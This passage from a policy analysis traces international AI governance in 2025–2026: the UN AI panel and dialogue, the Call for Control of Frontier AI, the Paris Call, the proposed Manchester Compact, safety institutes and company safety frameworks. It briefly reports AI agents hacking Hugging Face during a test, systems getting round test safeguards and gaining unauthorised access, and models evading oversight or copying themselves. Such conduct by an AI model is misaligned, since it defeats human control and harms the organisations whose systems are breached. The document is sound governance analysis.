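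The zero draft did not mention military AI. The second revision noted that the commitments in the earlier Compact concerned the "non-military domain", and the third applied this limit to the resolution itself. The fourth extended it to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) kept that wording. These changes, made over about six weeks, restrict the Panel's scientists to studying non-military AI.

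Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned in June that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. Frontier models are one example, since the same model can look for software flaws for a bank or an army. Under a strict reading, the Panel could study the bank's use but not the army's. It should still be able to study a terrorist group's use of AI to make a biological weapon, which is a crime rather than a military purpose, and loss of control, which can happen in a purely civilian laboratory. The limit therefore leaves most of the catastrophic-risk frame within the Panel's reach but excludes competition between armed forces, which may be one reason governments would deploy a model before they can control it.

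States already discuss autonomous weapons in a separate group of experts. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that in 2025 the group was still debating whether its definition should include the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word.

### What the Group of 77 wanted

In the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which Iraq delivered in March, the group wanted both bodies to keep their focus on sustainable development and asked for fellowships or training programmes. This only partly supports the assumption that developing countries weakened the Panel because they cared more about access to AI.

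But the group also wanted the Panel to publish more. It proposed annual reports, quarterly thematic digests and special reports, all covering AI's risks and governance as well as its opportunities. The Dialogue was to produce policy recommendations or shared governance frameworks. The statement called the elements paper "a good foundation" and listed several objections to it, none of them to early warnings. The group's plan for the Panel had a serious weakness. Government representatives would have made up its plenary and elected its bureau, with scientists working in groups below them, so governments could have put pressure on findings they disliked.

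The G77 lost on most of this structure but won more on capacity-building. In mid-June, Global Partners Digital reported that the group could not support the second revision. That draft's list of topics for the Dialogue covered capacity-building in two words, "capacity gaps". A week later, the third revision expanded the item to about 40 words, including a reference to high-performance computing. It also had a new paragraph with an instruction for the rest of the UN system to help. The item on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems" stayed the same from June until adoption.

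On the day of adoption, Iraq read out another G77 statement, *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), which described capacity-building as the group's first priority and also mentioned its demand for "a clear outcome for the dialogue". The final text hardly meets that demand. The drafts don't record who resisted a negotiated outcome, but it was not the G77, the largest group of states in the room. The broad majority wanted a more ambitious political process than it got, contrary to what a simple trade-off between breadth and depth would predict. Still, a more ambitious process might have produced a strong text on computing power and nothing on frontier models.

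### The vote of February 2026

The United States did not ask for a vote on the resolution in August 2025, even though the text mentions the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Soon afterwards, American diplomats said in their *Explanation of vote* on a set of disarmament resolutions that they rejected the goals in all UN texts. They were willing to stand alone at the August meeting, where, according to the UN's record, they demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it.

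By September, the US government was openly hostile. When the UN launched the Dialogue in New York, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* found that the United States was the only country to object. China supported a global framework and warned against AI governance becoming a "game of the club of wealthy nations".

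On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all 40 people whom Secretary-General António Guterres had recommended for the Panel, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they came from a field of more than 2,600 candidates. The United States, which had requested the recorded vote, and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote.

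The UN summary of the meeting gives several governments' reasons:

- The United States called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and wanted the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid.
- Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.
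- China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".
- The United Kingdom urged the members to publish rules on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements.
- Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that a vote had taken place at all.

None of these objections was to studying frontier risk. The United States objected to UN authority over a technology that would decide "economic and strategic competition", and it would have had the same grounds for opposing a panel on AI and farming. Nine days later, it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which gave the UN no role, so the choice of forum evidently matters to the Trump administration.

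The vote also shows that a majority can create an institution without the support of the leading AI power, but running it is harder. AEI, an American think tank, points out that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions and depends on money from its members, above all the United States. Resolution 79/325 provides for support "within existing resources" and encourages voluntary contributions. With that budget, the Panel can read published research, but it cannot require anything from the American companies whose models it most needs to understand.

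### The first Dialogue in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only kind of participant to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. People who chose to write to the UN are not a representative sample, and the ranking doesn't show how governments would have scored safety on its own. But it suggests that governments, more than companies, academics and campaigners, keep development at the top of the UN's agenda.

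The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola, for the EU, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. China and the G77 had already set out their priorities in New York. In Geneva, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, used its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) to ask for multilateral commitments with financing and measurable progress. At the opening, Guterres called for controls on autonomous weapons, which are outside the Dialogue's remit.

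One of the four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which had a session of almost three hours. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, later identified. Participants broadly agreed that AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks, that divides in computing power and skills persist, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. Frontier models, dangerous capabilities and loss of control do not appear in the list. The co-chairs were looking for agreement, so participants may have discussed these topics and disagreed about them.

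The Panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report on the first day that addressed the subject much more directly. Tanner and colleagues summarise the report's finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The report also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until it is clear. The Panel reported on capabilities even though negotiators had removed the word from its mandate.

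Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies, saying this would politicise the evidence. The briefs planned before the next annual report are on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. The last could cover tests of frontier models, but no brief is specifically about catastrophic risk.

### Whether the UN buries frontier risk

Critics of the UN process can point out that the resolution gives the Dialogue the purpose of helping AI contribute to the development goals and to close digital divides, and lists safety as one of seven topics under that purpose. No UN text discussed here calls on governments to test models, set thresholds or report incidents. Measured by depth, these texts place almost no demands on states with frontier AI developers.

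But the UN had made no commitment on frontier AI that it could drop. The Seoul ministers' work on thresholds came from a smaller group and lapsed in Paris, before negotiators in New York had produced a zero draft. The G7, also a small group, adopted nine leaders' declarations in June 2026 without mentioning the Hiroshima AI Process, its own scheme for developers to report on their safety practices, which had been updated only the month before. Promises on AI safety can therefore fade even in small groups.

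The Panel itself gives supporters a good argument. Within seventeen months, governments turned a sentence in a nonbinding compact into a body with 40 named members, three-year terms and a duty to report every year. The commitment hardened in the plain sense, and no summit declaration has produced a scientific body with a mandate from so many states. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise said that the Panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security.

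The Panel is a limited achievement because the summits had already led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs and which concentrates on the most capable systems. The Panel will probably do more to reach new audiences than to add new science. Ministers from countries that were never invited to Bletchley can now receive a report from experts their own diplomats helped to appoint, and may find its warnings harder to dismiss as a rich country's worry. There is no good evidence yet that any government has changed its policy as a result.

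The Dialogue may end before this is clear, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether to continue it. The co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, will also lead the consultations on "common understandings". South Korea co-hosted the summit where ministers described models that evade human oversight, so it can offer that wording if other governments are willing to accept it.

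## How the 2026 calls for control of frontier AI came about

On 21 February 2026, governments published a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries warned in the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models that AI systems were getting round test safeguards and gaining access to real computer systems without permission. A few leaders had arranged the Call among themselves, largely by phone, rather than through the summit series or the UN's Dialogue. Some of them gave their reasons at the time, so its causes are easier to trace than those of most declarations.

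### Evian and the fear of losing access

In June 2026, the G7 leaders invited the heads of AI companies to a working lunch at their summit in Evian, France. According to the G7 Research Group, the only earlier G7 summit with a formal session for business leaders was the 2011 one in Deauville, where the leaders met internet executives. The guests at Evian included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with the heads of smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere.

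A week earlier, the Trump administration had barred all non-Americans from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. According to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026), the order forced Anthropic to suspend access for every customer. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". Zach Meyers of the Brussels think tank CERRE thought the episode showed how vulnerable other countries would be if they lost access to advanced models.

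The talks in Evian were therefore partly about who could use frontier models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said afterwards that governments and companies were coming together around a forum in which democracies would develop safety standards. He expected the United States to lead it and said that standards could help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that Amodei and Hassabis also proposed an American-led coalition, which Canada supported.

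President Macron spoke of a platform for "a couple of democracies to define standards". He wanted better regulation to prevent an authoritarian regime from acquiring frontier models, according to *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). This is the security frame, whereas in the catastrophic-risk frame a model can be dangerous even when a careful democracy controls it.

The Next Web doubted that the coalition would work, because the American administration had just shown it was willing to act alone. By September, Carney and Macron were both working on initiatives that did not depend on Washington.

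### How Norway and Finland launched the Call

During the summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*). In September, people inside the leading companies began to issue their own warnings. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow AI development, and Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all voiced concern.

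Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, responded to the three executives by telling the news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He added that he was in close contact with colleagues abroad about how to respond politically. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported these remarks on 16 September, five days before the Call came out. Because Støre gave his reason before he had a text to defend, it is more credible than an explanation offered afterwards.

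*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Støre then texted Carney about the plan and, by his account, got a reply within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron on Saint Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland. Macron's government was meanwhile asking the UN Security Council to take up AI and security. On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call.

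Leaders and their aides told the Journal that they saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and economic growth. Støre said he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. Carney went further than the Call and proposed a "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them.

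This account comes from politicians who had an interest in appearing decisive, and Carney's reply within ten minutes suggests that he had already made up his mind. Still, the account fits Støre's earlier interview. It also suggests that most signatories joined a text that two governments had prepared, with little time for the kind of bargaining that weakened the Paris statement of 2025.

### What the Call asks for

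The first demand is for companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. "Mandatory" is stronger than any wording on testing in the earlier summit texts, but the demand is addressed to companies, which can make tests mandatory only for themselves. The second demand, addressed to governments and regional organisations, covers common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents but does not mention legislation. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said on the day of the launch that AI needed stronger regulation, so at least one sponsor probably had laws in mind.

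The third demand is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states this way would require governments to agree on the thresholds, somebody to test models against them, and the developer or its government to share the result. The Seoul ministers' work on thresholds lapsed, so the institution would have to start by getting governments to agree on them.

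A fact box in *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) gives the impression that the new body would summon states that cross the limits. The English text is milder and provides for a meeting of states once a model reaches some level of capability, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

None of the Call's three demands concerns the speed of AI development. The Call does refer to warnings that development could outpace governments' ability to manage the risks, and Støre said that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control. Stubb said he preferred cooperating to competing or a third option. That third option is slowing development in the Norwegian version of his remark, and withdrawing in the Finnish version published by the President of the Republic of Finland.

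An interviewer from the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Micaelsen, the minister who had just launched the call, what a call like this changes. He conceded that the question was fair, but said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had, since a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier.

### Did the access clauses bring in more countries?

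Two clauses in the Call use the inclusion frame. The leaders wanted to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. They also wanted countries in all regions to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Nine of the first 20 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, are outside Europe if Kazakhstan and Türkiye are counted as non-European.

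The clauses may have made the Call acceptable to these governments, although none seems to have said so publicly. They match what developing countries had asked for at the UN, and they cost the sponsors nothing, since the Call commits no money. They also address Kratsios's complaint that a focus on safety leaves poorer countries out.

There are reasons to doubt this inference. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich enough to buy expertise, and Kenya had little to lose from the Call and might have signed it without the clauses. The Paris Call of November mentions only in passing making evaluation results more accessible "to countries across different regions", yet four of the nine states that signed it are outside Europe, almost the same proportion.

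The clause on evaluation is also useful for safety. If a model causes an incident in Nairobi, a shared reporting system works only if someone there can recognise what happened and describe it in terms others understand. Inclusion and frontier safety require some of the same trained people here, so the drafters did not have to choose between them.

### The week at the United Nations

On the day the Call came out, the UN's new scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", referring to the Hugging Face hack. On Tuesday, Secretary-General Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. That month he also posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

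On Wednesday 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council. Delangue runs Hugging Face, so the Council heard from both the company that ran the test and the company its agents hacked. Aguirre recounts that all three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) presents the French foreign minister's reflections on the episode, which the magazine calls unprecedented.

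The Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Without their agreement, France could expect no more than a meeting. The meeting still put frontier risk before a body that deals with threats to peace, whereas safety had been one topic among several at the Dialogue in Geneva.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' statements but wanted "practical solutions". He asked every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. The Call includes none of these measures. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts went further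 and demanded a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

Another doubt is about the companies' influence. Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, points out that the Call echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body. A regulator based on a design by one of the companies it would oversee deserves some suspicion. But governments have used an international inspectorate for civilian nuclear material since the 1950s, long before Anthropic existed, and the Journal compares the leaders' plans to the nuclear treaties.

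### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

On 9 November, Macron brought together around 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part, although the United States did not sign the resulting Paris Call (Stanciuc). The Paris Call is about three times as long as the Call for Control. Companies signed it too, so developers made their own promises instead of receiving requests from governments.

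The first of its three main commitments is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to focus on dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Bletchley governments had described this danger less plainly.

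The second commitment is that everyone involved in AI should be accountable according to their role. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. This promise has an effect only where such standards exist. Under it, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to follow European rules on models they offer in Europe, which the law already requires.

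A few lines later, the text of the Paris Call published by Government.nl becomes much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The second qualifier weakens the promise most and may leave it requiring nothing new, because a company that currently gives evaluators a few days with a model could continue to do so and call that consistent with existing practice.

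The promise on shutdown is more substantial. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". Such mechanisms could help contain an accident that happens while a model is still in the laboratory, which tests before release would miss. But the promise covers only operations "within their control". It excludes open models that other people have downloaded, and it would also exclude a model that had copied itself to somebody else's computers, one of the cases that worried the ministers in Seoul. The text also does not specify when a developer must use the mechanism.

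Developers only "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove the safeguards from open models. Hugging Face, Mistral and several other signatories publish such models, which may explain the cautious wording.

The third commitment covers information sharing, incident reporting and early warning. Governments promise confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Outsiders can check whether these channels exist. On reporting between governments and companies, the signatories recognise the value of common categories for incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

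The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. It also has no deadlines and, like the earlier declarations, no body to check compliance. The criticism is fair, but the Paris Call does contain several promises that a journalist could check after a year, including whistleblower channels, shutdown mechanisms and published evaluation results.

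### Why the language came back when it did

The Bletchley and Seoul texts, the safety institutes and European governments' worries about relying on the United States all predated the February meeting in New Delhi. They may have influenced what leaders wrote in September, but they do not explain why catastrophic-risk language returned that month.

Three things were new: the American order of June that cut off Anthropic's models, the agent incidents, and the warnings from company heads. The incidents and warnings are the best-supported cause, although they are hard to separate, since the executives presumably had the incidents in mind. The Call for Control cites agents that broke into real systems and scientists and executives who were warning about the pace of development. This matches what Støre said on 16 September, and the Finnish announcement also gives the executives' warnings as background.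 The American order gave Canada and Europe a reason to organise without Washington, but leaders who were mainly afraid of losing access would have asked for guarantees of supply. The Call for Control asks for access to AI's benefits and to expertise, not to the models themselves.

Earlier declarations left fewer traces. The Call for Control names none of them. In the Élysée's copy of the Paris Call, the signatories credit five earlier efforts:

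- the Hiroshima process, the G7's scheme for developers
- the companies' safety commitments from Seoul
- the G7 meeting in Evian
- the Security Council meeting of 23 September
- the Call for Control

Only the first two predecessors listed are older than 2026, and both concern what developers should do. The list omits the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement, the New Delhi declaration and France's own statement of February 2025. Other documents may have influenced the drafters without being mentioned. Still, if the broad declarations had helped bring about the Paris Call, its French hosts would have had good reason to say so.

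The institutions created after Bletchley seem to have influenced what the 2026 calls said more than the decision to make them. The Paris Call gives the network of safety institutes a role in making test results comparable, which would have been difficult to promise if the network had not existed. But Norway and Finland, which were not at Bletchley, led the Call for Control in September, and Britain, which set up the first institute, was not part of it.

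Rivalry with Washington is a better explanation of who led the calls than of what they wanted. In June, the plan was for the United States to run a forum of democracies. If the Trump administration had accepted, the G7 might have issued a text on frontier safety, probably with more about China and less about a role for the UN.

This sequence fits neither hypothesis well. Canada and the EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February and the Call for Control in September, so the broad text did not crowd out their concern about frontier risk for long. The hardening hypothesis requires earlier promises to lead to later ones, but events were the main cause here.

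### The Manchester Compact and the missing powers

Three days after the Paris Call, Britain and Norway agreed to work together more closely on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 30 November, Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He hopes G20 leaders will sign it at a summit that November.

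Burnham based his case on advice from the AI Security Institute, which published a letter the same day at his request. He said the Institute believed, but was not certain, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months.

The idea predates the letter. Stanciuc reported on 22 September, ten weeks before the letter appeared, that Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement during the G20 presidency. The Institute may have advised him privately before then, and its letter gave him a stronger public argument. A cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, made the subject more pressing at home.

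The proposed compact has four parts, which the UK Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should have confidence that AI serves good ends, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The Institute is to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami.

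| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and outside checks | Mandatory tests before release, and enough access for evaluators | A common framework, and outside evaluation "where appropriate" | Independent experts can check risk management |
| Stopping a model | Not covered | Shutdown mechanisms, including during training | People can "step in" |
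| Incidents | Shared reporting | Early warning, and work on common categories | Quick reporting by developers |
| Capability thresholds | States meet when a model crosses one | None | None announced |
| New institution | To be explored | A "cooperation mechanism" to be explored | None announced |
| Deadline | None | None | Summit in November 2027 |

Like Britain, Guterres is aiming for late 2027. On 23 November, he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends in December 2026, so his successor would have to hold governments to the date.

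The G20 has an advantage over the groups behind the two calls because the United States and China are both members. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) discusses the need to involve both countries. Euronews' *Trump rejette une régulation mondiale de l'IA* (2026) reports that in mid-November Trump again rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi expressed interest in cooperating on safety. Xi risks little by expressing interest while American refusal makes a demanding agreement unlikely, but Britain can test whether he is serious.

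The G20 normally works by consensus, so its most reluctant member can limit what a text commits to. Washington might accept openness about risks more easily than outside checks on American companies. Brazil, India and Indonesia are also members, and the four guardrails don't mention poorer countries' access to AI, although Burnham has offered other governments the Institute's expertise. To get all these governments to agree, Britain may have to add paragraphs on development and weaken the one on independent experts. It could instead proceed with only the willing governments, but it has already signed a text like that in Paris.

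## What governments did after signing

Enough time has passed to check whether governments kept most of the promises they made between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits. It is harder to establish whether signing caused what they did afterward. An official document that names a declaration as its starting point is some evidence that it did, but officials also cite agreements to support things they already wanted to do.

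### Safety institutes

Britain launched the first AI safety institute at the Bletchley summit. The institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce on frontier models that the government had announced in April 2023, so the declaration didn't create it. It survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in 2024, and in October 2025 DSIT (2025), the ministry in charge of it, planned its budget up to 2030.

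The plan gives the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. This is a 9 percent cut followed by a freeze, and inflation will reduce the budget's real value further. According to a footnote, the money should "maintain current operations". The budget of ARIA, an agency that funds high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million over the same period. DSIT can move money between programmes, and it drew up these figures before the agent incidents of 2026, so later budgets may differ. But the number of models worth testing grows every year, so a flat budget will cover a smaller share of them.

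Other governments started later. In its April 2024 budget, five months after Bletchley, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an institute. Australia had no institute when it signed the leaders' texts in Seoul in May 2024, and it announced one eighteen months later. That is roughly what we would expect to see if the texts had hardened into policy, but other developments in AI during those eighteen months could also have persuaded the Australian government.

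China signed none of the Seoul texts, but it also built testing bodies. By early 2025 it had an AI safety association with evaluation hubs in Beijing and Shanghai, according to RUSI. Governments with large AI industries seem to want such bodies whether or not they have promised to create them.

The Biden administration announced an American AI safety institute during the Bletchley summit, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name four months earlier. The new names are weak evidence that the institutes became less focused on safety, since the British institute was still warning about loss of control in November 2026.

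### The network and the safety report

In Seoul, leaders said only that they would strive to build networks among their institutes, but six months later they had one. The founding statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), from a meeting in San Francisco, describes the members as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent. Few of the bodies that governments have set up for frontier AI are linked so directly to a declaration.

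Nine of the network's ten founding members were among the eleven signatories of the Seoul Statement of Intent. The tenth, Kenya, had signed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. Germany and Italy signed the Statement of Intent but did not join the network separately, but the European Commission joined. Some members had a "government mandated office" instead of an institute, which made it easier to join.

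In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The United States had chaired the network at the start of that year, and Britain now became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

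Officials' reasons for the work have changed along with the network's name. The founding statement promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, written ahead of the New Delhi summit, says the aim is to build trust and "support confident adoption". That moves the network some way from the catastrophic-risk frame towards the opportunity frame. The work itself has changed less, since members are still working out how to test advanced models. A meeting in Seoul produced a document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Developers are not obliged to follow it.

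The International AI Safety Report also began with a summit. Krishnamurthy (2025), in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, traces it to a mandate that 30 nations agreed to at Bletchley. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition. In Seoul, ministers resolved to support further reports of this kind, using one of the firmer verbs in the safety parts of their statement.

The French hosts then gave the report a poor reception. According to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, banners in the main hall of the Paris summit promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", while the report was discussed in a back room. The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), still came out, in the same month as the New Delhi summit. Britain's institute provides the secretariat, so the report did not depend on the next host's enthusiasm. Promises with their own staff seem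 more likely to survive a change of host than promises that need a place on the next agenda.

### The pledge on thresholds

The threshold pledge had no such protection. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals for thresholds before the summit in France.

Some work on thresholds did follow. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts what these thresholds should look like. The research team included staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that hosts much international work on AI policy. The team invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 responded to up to 98 statements each.

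The survey distinguished four kinds of threshold, which people often confuse:

- A risk threshold sets a limit on the probability and severity of harm, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths (an invented figure).
- A capability threshold pairs something a model can do with the precautions that must then be in place.
- A red line is a capability that would be unacceptable whatever the precautions.
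- A training compute threshold counts the calculations a developer used to train the model.

Most participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when a model crosses one. They disagreed about how much to rely on compute and reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold, which governments would have needed to do in a proposal. A few doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. The survey included no direct question about this, and Schuett and colleagues warn that it may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

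On 7 February 2025, just before the leaders met in Paris, Britain's institute and the OECD held a panel on risk thresholds. The announcement, *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, mentioned the ministers' ambition. According to the summary, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants looked at aviation, where the American regulator allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Some pointed out that AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate such a figure, and that a general-purpose model can fail in many more ways than a wing. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

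The organisers listed open questions, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. They wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process", though the ministers had wanted proposals by then. The survey paper appeared in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, whose statement did not mention thresholds.

Governments arguably half kept the pledge, since experts did meet and the pledge had only stated an ambition. Thresholds later became law by another route. Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and South Korea and California use 10<sup>26</sup>. These thresholds are easy to check, but they only determine which developers have extra duties. The Seoul ministers had wanted to know when a model becomes severely dangerous, and the survey's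 participants widely agreed that compute alone cannot show that.

### What the companies published

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in Seoul, and four more had joined by February 2025. They agreed to assess their models for severe risks, set risk thresholds, and explain what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not reduce enough. Each company was also to publish a safety framework covering these commitments before the Paris summit, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

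METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows who did so.

| Published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing yet | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

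That is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that companies from America, Europe, South Korea and the Emirates also fell short. By June 2026 Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Z.ai's chief executive had meanwhile signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

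The dates suggest that the commitments made a difference. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, before any summit. In August 2024 METR could compare three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) recorded nine more by March 2025, and the total was still twelve in December. If companies had simply been growing more worried about their models, new frameworks should have kept appearing. Instead, they clustered around the deadline and then stopped, which looks more like the effect of the deadline, though forthcoming European rules may have contributed.

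The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers, which allows a rough comparison between companies that signed and companies that did not. Five of the seven signatories had a framework, while neither of the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had one. Two companies are too few to prove much, and both are Chinese, so they face different laws and pressures. Chinese developers have also made domestic safety commitments that resemble the Seoul ones, according to an article that METR lists among its resources.

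The contents of the frameworks are less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. These scores are harsh for a young field, and one of the researchers had helped write the standard they applied. The team therefore added a fairer benchmark, a hypothetical company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve. It would have scored 54 percent, three times the median.

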